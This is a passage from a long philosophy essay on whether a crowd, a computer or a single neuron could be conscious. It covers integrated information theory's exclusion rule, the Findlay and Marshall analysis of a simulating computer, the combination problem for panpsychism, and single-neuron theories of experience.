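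What the theory implies about the Chinese gym depends first on how the tokens travel. If they go only from the players who receive the question to the players who give the answer, with no loops back, the gym as a whole has a value of zero, as do many simple artificial networks. If there are loops, the value may be positive, but the weak points lie between the players. Cutting one player off stops a few tokens, whereas a cut through the middle of her brain interrupts communication among billions of neurons. On any plausible numbers, the theory implies that the players are conscious and the gym isn't.

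The theory compares what happens from one update to the next, and an update can take a millisecond or an hour, so the slowness of the tokens is not why the gym loses. A whole player, with arms and legs, is presumably less integrated than the conscious part of her brain, so she fails the test for being a unit. The gym therefore can't easily win by counting each player as a single unit.

But if we replaced the players with simple counting devices, the gym might become conscious, even though the tokens would move exactly as before, provided that it had loops and that no device had a higher value than the gym. Putnam's condition had the same odd consequence, but integrated information theory doesn't require the gym to meet any standard of intelligence. A handful of devices in a loop might have some experience, though very little.

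Suppose that surgeons run fibres directly between the players' brains and keep adding more. To use invented numbers, suppose each brain has a value of 40 and the linked gym starts at 5. Until the gym's value passes 40, only the players are conscious. When it does, the gym becomes conscious and every player whose brain it includes loses consciousness at once. Many critics reject this result because nothing inside any single brain needs to have changed. The last few fibres might not affect what anybody does. If so, the players would go on counting tokens and would still say they were awake if asked.

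If one player's brain has a value of 45, the search selects it first. That rules out the whole gym, but the gym without her is still a candidate. If its value is above 40, she remains a separate person while all the other players become part of a single mind. The gym's complex could also include only some regions of each brain. The remaining regions can then form small complexes of their own, so a player's head might contain part of a large subject and the whole of a tiny one.

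### Why a computer breaks into pieces

Albantakis and colleagues discuss very small networks. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to something larger, a basic computer that simulates another system. They asked whether a machine that copies everything a conscious system does must be conscious too.

The system to be copied has four on/off units, P, Q, R and S, each of which affects what the group does next. The computer that Marshall and colleagues describe has 117 units. Its data registers hold the current state of the simulated P, Q, R and S, and other registers store a table listing which state follows each of the 16 possible states. A switching circuit called a multiplexer uses the table and the current state to find the next state, and buffers hold the result until a clock lets it through. The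 computer needs eight updates for each step of the original, but it goes through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

| | Original system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step | 1 | 8 |
| φₛ of the whole | above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1, containing all four units | 24 |
| Φ | high for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

The four units therefore make up one subject, but the computer as a whole does not. It breaks into 24 small complexes, each with hardly any experience and none resembling the system the computer simulates. According to Marshall and colleagues, grouping the computer's units into larger ones, such as whole registers, doesn't change this, because everything has to pass through a few central components, or bottlenecks.

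They then had the computer simulate a different system, four units that follow a simple rule known as Rule 110. This system's causal structure was very different from the previous one's, but the computer's complexes changed little. So according to the theory, a computer's experience, if it has any, hardly depends on its program. This is also true of larger computers, and Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could perhaps simulate every neuron in a person's brain without having that person's experience.

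Differences of this kind can also arise without a computer. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) presents three systems of three units each that carry out the same function. Two are complexes with the same φₛ, though one has a lower Φ than the other. The third has a φₛ of zero and splits into two smaller complexes.

The result applies to Chalmers's chain of replacements, because the chain ends with a single agent, the most extreme kind of bottleneck. The theory's supporters would expect the system's consciousness to disappear somewhere along the chain, either when an overlapping set comes to have more integrated information than the whole or when the whole's integrated information falls to zero. Chalmers objected to a sudden loss because no known fundamental law contains such a jump, but the exclusion rule would be a law that does. He can reply that the jump is a reason to doubt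 the rule, and this reply has some force because the theory's own grounds for exclusion are weak.

The theory doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Searle never said which causal powers matter, but the theory gives an answer that others can examine. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to standard computer designs. They leave open whether neuromorphic machines, whose circuits imitate nerve cells working in parallel, might have larger complexes.

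This is evidence against functionalism only if integrated information theory is true. The calculation shows what follows from the theory's definitions, and a functionalist who is already convinced that perfect copies of a mind have minds will count the result against the theory.

### What the experiments have tested

Some of the evidence for the theory concerns integration in general. Consciousness fades in deep sleep, when slow waves interrupt the interaction between brain areas, and often during seizures, when huge numbers of neurons fire together and the brain has few distinct states available. Researchers have also used this idea to build the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied and widespread the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. Marshall and colleagues say the index reliably separates conscious from unconscious patients, and they credit the theory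 with predicting this. The result is a success for the theory, but the index does not calculate φₛ, and a theory without exclusion could predict the same thing.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding test so far. It compared integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory, a version of the workspace view that gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, while neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Brain scans were used for 120 of them, recordings of the magnetic fields around the head for 102, and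 electrodes inside the skull for 34.

Integrated information theorists expected the back of the cortex to hold the contents of experience for as long as the picture was visible. In the electrode recordings, a computer could use activity there to tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy for roughly that long. With activity from the prefrontal cortex, it was about 70 per cent accurate, and for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Some responses at the back also tracked how long the picture stayed on the screen. But the theorists had also predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised throughout, and these areas did not. Ferrante and colleagues regard this as a challenge to the claim that the connections within a network determine consciousness.

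The rival theory did no better. It predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared, but this was generally missing. According to the commentary *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed, and the researchers declined to name a winner. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published a plan for similar tests in monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

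These experiments tested supporters' claims about where the main complex is in the brain, not the mathematics that defines a complex. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly and that theorists could keep it while revising their claims about the brain. The prediction about the back of the cortex comes closest to testing exclusion, because supporters have to explain why the prefrontal cortex, which is well connected to the rest of the cortex, isn't part of the conscious system. Their explanation would be that including it lowers φₛ. But nobody has calculated φₛ with and without the prefrontal cortex, and other theories also place experience at the back of the brain.

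The calculation is hard even for small systems. The 117-unit computer has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ possible sets of units, and Marshall and colleagues could analyse it only because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. A brain is far larger and lacks such a convenient structure.

Even if we knew the values, exclusion would be difficult to test. Someone would have to show that when two systems with positive values overlap, only the one with the higher value is conscious. The systems' reports would be the obvious evidence, but the theory allows systems to behave identically and differ in consciousness. Critics have used this point, in the unfolding argument, against the theory as a whole. It is a particular problem for testing exclusion, since a player who had just lost consciousness because the gym's value was higher could still insist that she was conscious.

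## The view that a mind is made of smaller minds

If the exclusion rule is false, a gym full of conscious players might itself be conscious, and its experiences might even consist of theirs. The American psychologist and philosopher William James thought that experiences could not add up in this way. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he imagines giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. The men stand in a row or a tight bunch, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can. James says there would be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

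He argues the same about feelings. If a hundred of them were packed together, each would remain the feeling it was and contain no awareness of the others. If a consciousness of the whole group arose, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and "a totally new fact". Some law of nature might produce it whenever the hundred came together, but the hundred would not be its parts, and nobody could deduce it from them.

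### Twelve men and a hall of players

James argued against the theory that minds are compounds of tiny bits of feeling, but he understood its appeal. If evolution only rearranges atoms, it is hard to see how even a tiny amount of consciousness could suddenly appear. So some evolutionary philosophers proposed that every atom had a little consciousness from the start.

One of his objections is that nothing ever really combines. He says muscle fibres pull together only because they pull on the same tendon, and water is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in new positions, where they affect other things differently. But if nothing combines, there are no brains or gyms either, so the objection gives no special reason to doubt that minds combine.

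His comparison with algebra is better. The idea of *a* and the idea of *b* do not amount to an idea of *a* and *b* together, just as a² + b² is not (a + b)². If a is 2 and b is 3, the first expression equals 13 and the second equals 25. The difference, 12, is 2ab, the term that contains both numbers. Similarly, if one man thinks "dogs" and another thinks "bark", no thought contains both words.

James's twelve men don't interact, whereas the players do, so perhaps interaction could supply what is missing, though conversation wouldn't. If the men told one another their words, each would soon think the whole sentence, but there would still be no thirteenth thought belonging to the group. The players' tokens carry no words, so exchanging them wouldn't give even the individual players a thought of the whole sentence.

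But passing tokens does give the gym an organisation that the row of men lacks. The gym would stop giving correct answers if half the players left, whereas if half the men left the row, the rest would go on thinking their words as before.

The philosopher Herbert Spencer had argued that hearing a musical tone consists of many tiny feelings, one for each blow of the air on the ear. James replied that the nerves may merge the blows before there is any feeling, so that one slow process in the cortex goes with one feeling. He also pointed out that cutting the paths between parts of a brain breaks up a person's consciousness. If bits of feeling could join by themselves, they could join across the cut, and the person's consciousness should stay whole.

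So James thought physical interaction affects which feelings exist, though not by assembling them from smaller ones. On this view, the tokens in the gym could at most produce a new mind, whose thoughts would not be made of the players' thoughts. James didn't believe actual crowds have such minds, and he took talk of "public opinion" to be symbolic. But his example of the twelve men gives us no reason to rule out such a mind in a crowd organised like a brain.

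### Why panpsychists need small subjects

Panpsychists think the basic constituents of matter have experience, presumably of a very simple kind, but they need not think that tables do. Goff gives the main argument for panpsychism in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*. Physics describes how an electron behaves, but not what it is apart from its behavior. For example, physics describes its mass in terms of resisting acceleration and attracting other things, and its charge in terms of repelling some things and attracting others. The only matter whose inner nature we know anything about is the matter in our own heads, and some of that has experience. Goff thinks the simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter has the same kind of inner nature.

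Even if electrons have experiences, we still need to know how those experiences relate to a person's. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers distinguishes two main answers. According to constitutive panpsychism, a person's experience is nothing more than the particles' experiences and arrangement, just as a wall is nothing more than its arranged bricks. According to emergent panpsychism, a person's experience is something additional that the particles produce through a law of nature.

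Chalmers prefers the constitutive form because it lets experiences have effects. Suppose physics can explain every movement of your hand as you pull it off a hot stove. A pain separate from those physical causes would seem to have no effect on the movement. But if your pain consists of the experiences of particles, and those experiences underlie the particles' physical powers, then your pain causes whatever those experiences cause, including the movement of your hand.

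Another reason is that panpsychists want to avoid sudden jumps in nature. *The Real Combination Problem* (Coleman, 2013) describes them as rejecting the idea that consciousness arises from wholly mindless matter. They would gain little by then letting large minds arise unexplained from small ones. Coleman considers a woman who feels cold and tired and smells roast beef at the same time. According to constitutive panpsychism, some particles in her brain supply the coldness, others the tiredness and others the smell. But if every particle is a subject with its own experience, panpsychists must also explain why there is a subject who has all three experiences.

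### Subjects, qualities and structure

The philosopher William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995. Chalmers divides it into at least three problems.

| What has to combine | The difficulty | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Many small subjects don't seem to guarantee one large one | Twelve men with one word each, and nobody with the sentence |
| Qualities | Physics has only a few basic properties, so there are presumably only a few basic qualities | The same few ingredients would have to make up both the look of red and the smell of beef |
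| Structure | The arrangement of a brain is unlike the arrangement of an experience | A red disc looks smooth and round, but the neurons involved are neither red nor in a smooth disc |

Solving one problem may leave the others unsolved. If something is both red and white at the same spot, it is pink, and someone aware of both colors there would plausibly be aware of pink. But if one person sees red and another sees white, nobody has to see pink. A panpsychist who found the right basic qualities would still have to explain how they come together in one subject.

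The structure problem is less familiar, but Chalmers considers it one of the hardest for constitutive panpsychism. He thinks the best reply is that experience matches the brain's organisation of information rather than its spatial layout. What you see seems to correspond to visual information in your brain. But particles interact through physical forces, and it is unclear why their experiences should instead combine according to how the brain organises information.

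The gym would not lack qualities, since its human players already experience colours and smells. But their hundreds of views of hands and tokens do not have the structure of a conversation about elephants.

### The argument that subjects don't add up

Goff has done most to turn James's remarks about subjects into an explicit argument. In an earlier paper he imagined seven subjects, each seeing one colour of the spectrum. It seems that all seven could exist without an eighth who sees white. His general argument, slightly simplified, runs:

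1. For any group of subjects, we can conceive of just those subjects having just those experiences, with no further subject.
2. Whatever we can coherently conceive of is possible, provided that we fully understand what we are conceiving of.
3. When we think of an experience in terms of how it feels, we fully understand what it is.
4. So any group of subjects could exist, with the experiences they have, without any further subject.
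5. So the subjects in a group, with their experiences, cannot account for a further subject.
6. So panpsychism is false.

The first premise is easy to accept about twelve men in a row, but less obvious about the particles of a working brain, since we have no idea what their experiences would be like. Chalmers nevertheless thinks the premise still has considerable support even if we add every physical fact about the group. We can apparently conceive of a body whose particles are arranged exactly like yours and all have their experiences, but which has no experience as a whole.

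The proviso in the second premise deals with cases such as water. Someone who knew no chemistry could conceive of water without hydrogen because their idea of water wouldn't reveal what water is, though such water is impossible. But we know exactly what it would be for an object to have a million sides, so Goff concludes that such an object is possible if its description contains no contradiction.

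Goff makes a similar point about Lego. A philosopher who doesn't believe in composite things can coherently say that the bricks are stacked in the shape of a tower but there is no tower. This doesn't show that such a situation is possible, because the ordinary idea of a Lego brick doesn't reveal what plastic is made of. He thinks feelings are different, because when we attend to a pain we learn what it is to feel that way.

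Many materialists reject the third premise. They think that a pain is a brain state and that feeling it doesn't reveal this. Panpsychists can't easily give the same reply, because they usually reject materialism by the same sort of reasoning. They say that we can conceive of a body physically like ours with no experience, and infer that physical facts don't guarantee experience. They therefore need to explain why conceivability is good evidence against materialism but not in this argument.

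Goff accepts the argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. According to step 4, subjects don't guarantee a further subject merely by existing and having their experiences. Bricks don't guarantee a wall merely by existing either, because somebody has to lay them. So perhaps subjects produce a further subject when they stand in the right relation.

### A bond between subjects

Goff calls this relation phenomenal bonding. He admits we have no clear idea of it and thinks we should expect this. Each of us can introspect only one subject, so introspection can't show us how two are related, and we can't see subjects as subjects by looking at brains. Physics describes relations only by their mathematics and their effects, so for all we know, bonding is the inner nature of some relation that physics already describes, such as distance.

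That leaves the proposal with very little content. We know that bonding would make a further subject only because Goff defines it as the relation that does. He accepts some mystery because he finds the theory attractive on other grounds. But he also thinks that the combination problem, taken as a challenge to *constitutive* panpsychism, is insoluble. Bonded subjects may produce a larger one in a way that anyone who understood the bond could make sense of. On his view, though, the larger subject is then something over and above them, so we again have to ask what is left for it to do.

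Chalmers raises a further difficulty about where bonding stops. If any two things at some distance from each other are bonded, then everything is bonded to everything else, and there may be only one enormous subject. If each bonded pair forms a separate subject, there are far too many small ones. A panpsychist needs a relation that joins the particles in your brain to one another but not to those in your hat. Goff's definition doesn't identify the relation that bonds subjects, so we can't use it to determine whether passing tokens bonds the players.

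Gregory Miller (2018), in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, argues that phenomenal bonding can support a constitutive version of the view. He suggests that the bond is co-consciousness, the relation between the sight of a bird and the sound of its chirp when you experience them together. Each of us knows this relation from our own experience. Miller suggests that we can extend the idea to experiences in different subjects, much as we extend the idea of one thing happening before another from minutes to the history of the universe.

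In *Against Phenomenal Bonding*, Siddharth (2021) objects to both proposals. Against Goff, he imagines somebody defining a relation called volume contraction. Two cubes in this relation, each with a volume of one unit, touch along a face without overlapping, yet together fill only 1.5 units of space. Defining the relation doesn't make it possible, and Siddharth thinks Goff has likewise assumed what is in dispute.

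Against Miller, he points out that co-consciousness as we know it joins *qualities* in one subject, while the bond has to join *subjects*. Extending "before" from events minutes apart to events ages apart doesn't change the kind of thing it joins. Siddharth adds that such a loose method would also justify volume contraction. Two unit cubes that partly overlap fill less than two units of volume, and the method would let us extend that idea to cubes that only touch.

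Siddharth's complaint about Goff seems right if Goff wants to explain how subjects combine, and not just to show that one argument against combination is invalid. His comparison with cubes is less fair. We can prove from the definition of volume that two touching cubes fill two units. To get a similar contradiction from joined subjects, he has to assume that a subject can't be made of other subjects and that no two subjects can share an experience. Defenders of combination deny both assumptions, so he has shown that the bond is unexplained but hardly that it is impossible.

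### Qualities without subjects

Coleman agrees that subjects can't combine and concludes that panpsychists should stop attributing subjects to basic matter. On this view, particles may have qualities without being aware of them. In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, Coleman calls these qualities unexperienced qualia. They are just like the properties we experience, except that nobody experiences them. For example, redness of the kind you see in a tomato could exist somewhere in your brain before anybody experienced it. Chalmers calls the view panqualityism.

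This avoids the problem of adding up subjects, since there are no small ones to add. But a person is a subject, so Coleman still has to explain how awareness of the qualities arises. According to Chalmers, Coleman holds that a person becomes aware of a quality when it plays the right causal role in that person's mind.

Chalmers objects that we can apparently conceive of all the qualities being present and all the causal roles being filled without anyone being aware of anything. Philosophers call the beings in this case awareness zombies. Anyone who thinks that causal roles alone can't explain experience has much the same reason to think they can't explain awareness. Coleman has replied, and still considers panqualityism the best hope for explaining consciousness.

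On his view, organisation turns qualities that nobody experiences into somebody's experience, so a mind is not made of smaller minds. If we applied this view to the gym, we would ask whether the gym's organisation makes it aware of anything. The players' own experiences would matter no more than they do to a functionalist.

### New subjects and merged subjects

Emergent panpsychists accept James's hundred-and-first feeling as a new fact and add a law of nature that produces it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem*, the summing argument much less obviously threatens such views, because they treat human subjects as fundamental. Chalmers suggests that integrated information theory can be read this way, with its rule linking integration to consciousness as the added law.

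A law of this kind could give the gym a mind even if no player's experience became part of it. But the world would then contain many more basic things, and we would have to explain what the new mind does. If particles already account for all movement, the mind either has no effects or is a second cause of what the particles would have caused anyway. Otherwise, it must change how the particles move, which would mean that physics as we know it is incomplete.

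Seager has suggested instead that small subjects merge into a large one and stop existing separately. Chalmers argues that if the small subjects still exist when the large one does, the original problem remains, and if they don't, they may have caused the large subject but can't be what it consists of now. Quantum physics has something like merging, since two entangled particles share a state that doesn't divide into one state for each. But Chalmers doubts that brains contain entanglement as stable and extensive as a mind would need.

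A panpsychist could avoid the combination problem by identifying your mind with a single particle in your brain. But particles of the same type are alike, so the universe would presumably be full of minds exactly like yours. It is also hard to see how anything so simple could have an experience as complicated as looking round a room.

### Sharing a part's experiences

The philosopher Luke Roelofs has worked out the most detailed defence of combination. In *Combining Minds*, a doctoral thesis that later became a book, Roelofs (2015) questions the assumption that an experience can belong to only one subject. If a whole can have the very same experiences that its parts have, it has the hundred feelings that are already there, and we don't need to explain a hundred-and-first.

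Schwitzgebel (2021) compares this to mass in *Combining Minds*, his review of the book. You may weigh 70 kilos and your brain 1.5, but nobody thinks that you and your brain together weigh 71.5. In the panpsychist form of Roelofs's view, any collection of things shares the experiences of all its parts, so even a shoe and a planet together make up a subject, though not one that can think.

Roelofs also offers a more restrictive version for people who aren't panpsychists, in *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*. It starts from the fact that your brain is part of both your body and the solar system. It is natural to say that you, the whole organism, share your brain's experiences, but odd to say that the solar system does. Your brain controls what your body does and responds to what happens to it, but has almost no effect on the planets.

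Roelofs proposes that a whole shares a part's experience to the extent that the part's connections make the experience sensitive to events elsewhere in the whole, give it control over them and coordinate it with them. The experience must also play the same or a similar role in the whole as in the part. Suppose a body had one brain in its head and another in its foot. If only the brain in the head controlled the body, the whole would share that brain's experiences. If the two brains controlled the body together, the whole would share the experiences of both.

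Roelofs admits that having both sets is still not the same as having them *together*, which was the point of James's algebra. Two people can learn to steer one robot smoothly without their experiences becoming any more unified than in ordinary social life. Something further must join experiences into one. Roelofs calls it phenomenal binding, but says that the name only marks a gap in what we know. In another paper, Roelofs argues that experiences of different subjects can probably be unified only if the subjects overlap, by sharing parts or by one being part of the other, and two separate players share no parts.

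Schwitzgebel thinks Roelofs is right that the privacy of experience looks less certain once we consider subjects that share part of a brain. Chalmers makes a more serious objection. We can apparently conceive of the small subjects without any whole that shares their experiences. If so, sharing doesn't follow from the facts about the parts, and Roelofs needs to add it as a further principle.

This objection matters more in some cases than in others. When we say that a body feels the pain its brain feels, we may only be describing one pain in two ways, much as we call a car noisy because its engine is, so little seems left to explain. But when a panpsychist says that trillions of tiny experiences make up your view of a room, your experience is supposed to be unlike any of them. The example of the body and brain gives that claim much less support.

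### Roelofs's condition in the gym

Consider player A again. While she counts her neighbours' tokens, she has a toothache and sometimes remembers a holiday.

| A's experience | Do events elsewhere in the gym affect it? | Does it affect them? | Does the gym share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting five tokens | Yes, because her neighbours handed them over | Yes, because she then hands tokens on | Slightly, if at all |
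| Toothache | No | Only if it makes her miscount | No |
| Remembering a holiday | No | Only if it distracts her | No |

Even A's counting is a poor candidate. It guides her hands and she can tell you the total, but in the gym as a whole it contributes to only one of a huge number of steps. If somebody asked the gym in Chinese how many tokens it had just received, the answer would not express A's total. A pain in your brain makes you limp and complain, so it plays much the same role in you as in your brain, whereas A's counting plays a very different role in the gym than it does in A.

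The gym would share a player's experience more fully if that player ran it. Suppose one player secretly knew Chinese, read every question and dictated the tokens so that the gym gave her answers. On Roelofs's condition, the gym might then share her understanding as your body shares your brain's, but the other players would only be carrying her messages.

Roelofs nevertheless argues that Block's China brain would be conscious. This is consistent, because a whole may have experiences that none of its parts share. The thesis separates cases in which the parts' experiences help to explain the whole's from cases in which the parts' arrangement explains them by itself. The China brain would be the second kind of case if the nation felt a pain that no citizen felt.

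In a reply to a reader, Roelofs is less confident about the Chinese room. They favour the systems reply insofar as it means we shouldn't dismiss a mind because it has people as parts. But everything in the room passes through one slow worker, so they suspect that the room may have no mind of the sort we know. The gym has many workers acting at once, so this particular doubt doesn't apply to it.

### Whether the gym needs its players' minds

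A functionalist who thinks the gym has a mind bases this on its organisation, as Chalmers does in his chain of replacements, not on the players' own experiences. So if James and Goff are right that minds don't add up, a crowd could still have a mind, but that mind would not be made of the members' minds.

A successful theory of combination also wouldn't show that the gym understands Chinese. James's twelve men each had one word of a sentence, so joining their thoughts might produce a thought of the whole sentence. But no player in the gym knows any Chinese. If we could pool everything the players know, the result would be a mind that knew every list and total in the hall. Searle's man who memorises the rule book is in nearly the same position, and he says he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

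The problem therefore troubles constitutive panpsychists most. Coleman (2012), in *Combination for Panpsychists*, explains why even a modest gap in their account is serious. Panpsychism is supposed to be preferable to materialism because it makes the origin of minds intelligible, and it loses that advantage if nobody can say how small experiences make up large ones. Roelofs (2020) likewise thinks panpsychists have to explain human consciousness better than materialists do, since otherwise there was no point in attributing experiences to particles.

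In *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, Mendelovici replies that other theories have similar problems. Everyone has to explain how the sight and sound of a bird belong to one experience, how mental states come to have structure, and how new ranges of qualities arise. She suggests that we are all ignorant of some key facts about how mental things combine, which would make the panpsychist's ignorance less embarrassing.

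She has a point about unity, structure and qualities. But a materialist who thinks that neurons feel nothing doesn't have to explain how many subjects combine into one. Neither does Searle, who holds that neurons cause consciousness without being conscious themselves.

Materialists face a related problem if they believe that one conscious thing can contain another. Schwitzgebel notes that, under most theories, a brain, some of its parts and perhaps a company could all count as conscious. Anyone who accepts such a theory, and has no rule against nesting, must say how these subjects' experiences are related. They could be separate, or the whole could share some of its parts' experiences, as Roelofs proposes. But a materialist can choose either answer without having to claim that the larger mind is made of the smaller ones.

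## The view that single neurons are the subjects of experience

If minds can't combine, the subject of a person's experience might be something small that has all of that experience by itself. James discussed the idea that this could be a brain cell. On one version, which he called polyzoism or multiple monadism, every brain cell has its own consciousness, which no other cell knows about. On another, a single ruling or "pontifical" cell has all of the person's experience. James knew of no evidence for a ruling cell. He also objected that a cell is made of molecules just as a brain is made of cells, so a cell is no more a single thing than a brain is.

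Sevush (2005) argues in *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* that James overlooked a third possibility. Many cells could each have a person's whole experience at the same time, and their combined output could look like the work of one mind. Jonathan Edwards, a biomedical scientist in London, independently reached much the same conclusion.

### Why Edwards thinks it has to be a cell

We experience colour, shape, sound and touch together. Edwards (2005), in *Is Consciousness Only a Property of Individual Cells?*, argues that the signals passing between neurons are not physically together, since each travels along its own fibre. They can come together only inside a cell that receives them. He concludes that an experience with many parts must belong to a single cell. Since it is unlikely that only one neuron is conscious, he suggests that every neuron has a version of our consciousness, or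 at least some form of sentience.

In James's example, twelve men each have one word of a sentence. According to the argument, if all twelve told their words to the same listener, that listener would think the whole sentence. Edwards believes that a neuron is such a listener and that the brain contains no larger one.

He defends this last claim in a forum post, *RoboMary in free fall*. He argues that an experience is a way the world affects something, whereas a cell's firing is a way the cell affects other things. So the firing of many cells can't be an experience unless they all signal to the same thing. He thinks that if simultaneous events in five of your brain cells made up an experience by themselves, there would be no principled reason to leave out events in two of your neighbour's. The connections between your cells don't provide such a reason, in his view, because they link earlier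 events to later ones, and the parts of an experience have to be present at once.

Integrated information theory does give a principled reason for leaving out the neighbour, because cutting the few links between two people's brains makes almost no difference. Edwards could reply that this measure compares one moment with the next and doesn't identify anything that the whole pattern affects at once. But an ordinary description of a neuron doesn't identify such a thing either. A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites. In the cells that interest Sevush, the furthest branches are 1.3 millimetres from the cell body, and signals combine on separate branches before travelling to the cell body. These events also happen in different places, one after another, so the argument against networks may count against the cell too.

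In *The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons* (2023), Edwards and Somov try to solve this difficulty with physics. Modern physics treats some vibrations that extend through a whole piece of matter, such as certain sound waves, as single units. If a wave of this kind ran through a neuron's dendrites, all the electrical potentials there might affect it in one indivisible event. The wave would then be the subject of experience. Edwards and Somov admit they are speculating that suitable waves exist in neurons. They think the most likely place for one is the cell's internal skeleton, which includes fine tubes called microtubules. In a 2023 review of their paper, Louis Irwin objects that there is no credible evidence that microtubules directly affect a neuron's electrical activity.

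Sevush speculates instead that quantum entanglement joins events across part of a dendritic tree. Neither proposal is supported by direct evidence, and without something like them, James's objection about molecules still applies.

### Sevush's cells

Sevush first looks for a brain region that receives signals about everything a person can talk about experiencing. He settles on the left lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the front of the brain. Signals about sight, sound, touch, taste, smell, emotion and memory all reach it, and it adjoins Broca's area, which helps to produce speech. He proposes that certain large cells in this region, the layer 5 pyramidal neurons, each receive a similar copy of the whole pattern of signals, so each would have a similar experience. He thinks most other neurons have experiences too, but simple ones that don't directly affect what the person does.

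He doesn't estimate how many cells share a person's experience, though he expects copies throughout the region. Edwards and Somov suggest that each head contains thousands or millions of such cells, some with fuller versions of the experience than others.

More recent evidence counts against Sevush's choice of region. In the electrode recordings that tested integrated information theory against its rival, prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects much more briefly than activity at the back of the cortex did. Sevush could reply that electrodes may miss a pattern inside the dendrites, or he could locate the conscious cells in another region, since he says other neurons might serve equally well. But he rejected one obvious alternative, the parietal lobe, because it gets no direct information about smell.

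### What one neuron receives and computes

According to Edwards and Somov, a neuron usually receives signals from about 10,000 others. Sevush says each human cortical pyramidal neuron has 20,000 to 40,000 synapses. If only 40 of these inputs took part in an experience, and each could be on or off, they could form 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about 1.1 trillion. Edwards and Somov also cite the neurobiologist Horace Barlow, who calculated in the 1970s that our experiences draw on about 1,000 signals at a time.

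These figures rebut the objection that a neuron takes in too little to see a landscape. But they aren't evidence that it does see one, since a water-treatment works that serves 40,000 homes has just as many inputs.

The number of possible patterns also matters only if different patterns affect the cell differently. Player A in the gym receives 1 green token from B, 2 from C and 3 from D when they are on. Her total is 3 whether only B and C are on or only D is, so the total doesn't distinguish the two cases. A neuron that merely added its inputs would likewise turn thousands of signals into one number.

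Real neurons do more than this. Sevush reviews evidence that neighbouring inputs on a dendrite alter one another's effects and that separate branches do some of their processing independently. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in *Science* that electrical events in the dendrites of human cortical neurons could allow one cell to respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single unit that works like player A cannot do that, whatever its threshold, but a small network of such units can.

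This makes a neuron a better candidate for a subject of experience than the simple picture suggests. But it also makes the neuron look more like a small gym than a single player, so someone who denies that a gym can have a unified experience has to explain why a cell can.

Some recordings from people's brains seem at first to support the view more directly. According to Irwin, researchers have found cells in the medial temporal lobe, deep in the side of the brain, that respond to a particular object from different angles or to the same celebrity in different clothes. He gives an average of about eight cells per concept, but electrodes reach only a small sample of cells, so the real number is probably much larger.

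But these recordings show when a cell fires, whereas Edwards locates experience in the signals it receives. A cell that fires only for one actress might be receiving signals about an entire room, or only a few that mark her face. Sevush also holds that a cell's experience changes from moment to moment, rather than representing one person for life. Irwin worries that every new landscape would need a new neuron, and that the brain would run out of its 86 billion. This would be a serious problem if each cell could have only one experience, but a cell whose input changes can have many.

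Sevush considers recordings from the prefrontal cortex more relevant, because some cells there respond to combinations of sight and sound, or of sight, sound and touch. He predicts that researchers will find cells that respond to the full range of sensations, emotions and memories, and says that a determined but unsuccessful search would count against his theory. Finding such cells would show that the signals meet in one cell, as his theory requires, but not that the cell feels anything, since a burglar alarm can also respond to a combination of noise, movement and heat.

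### The claim that every living cell is conscious

Arthur Reber, František Baluška and others make the separate claim that consciousness is a basic feature of life. Brunel University's *New theory of consciousness* describes a study in the journal *EMBO Reports* according to which consciousness is present in everything from the smallest cells to the most complex organisms. On this theory, both an amoeba and a liver cell have experiences.

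Edwards and Sevush don't need this claim, and Edwards doubts that being alive has much to do with being a subject. The claim also wouldn't be enough to establish their view if it were true. Even if an amoeba feels something very simple, it doesn't follow that a neuron can see a sunset. The theory also doesn't deny that whole animals are conscious, whereas Edwards holds that a human brain has no experience beyond that of its cells.

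In a 2024 opinion piece in *EMBO Reports*, David Robinson and colleagues argued that the theory lacks empirical evidence. Cells detect and respond to food and poison, but a smoke detector also detects and responds to smoke, so the theory's defenders need some other reason to think that a cell's chemistry comes with feelings.

### Losing a cell, and speaking for the others

People lose neurons without noticing any change in their experience. Edwards and Sevush expect this, though it would be surprising if there were one ruling cell. If a million cells each see the same room, the death of one removes one subject and leaves the others' view unchanged. Sevush therefore predicts that only damage to nearly the whole left lateral prefrontal cortex would end the experiences a person can report. He knew of no case that tested this cleanly, because patients who had lost the entire region also had extensive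 damage elsewhere.

Speech is harder to explain, because producing a sentence takes many neurons. In another 2023 review, Jim Stone asks which neuron is reporting when he tells the story of his life. Edwards and Somov would say that no single neuron is. They imagine 160,000 Marines in black, each with a white banner. An officer asks who is president, and each Marine raises his banner or keeps it down according to his own instructions. Seen from a plane, the banners form a picture of Joe Biden.

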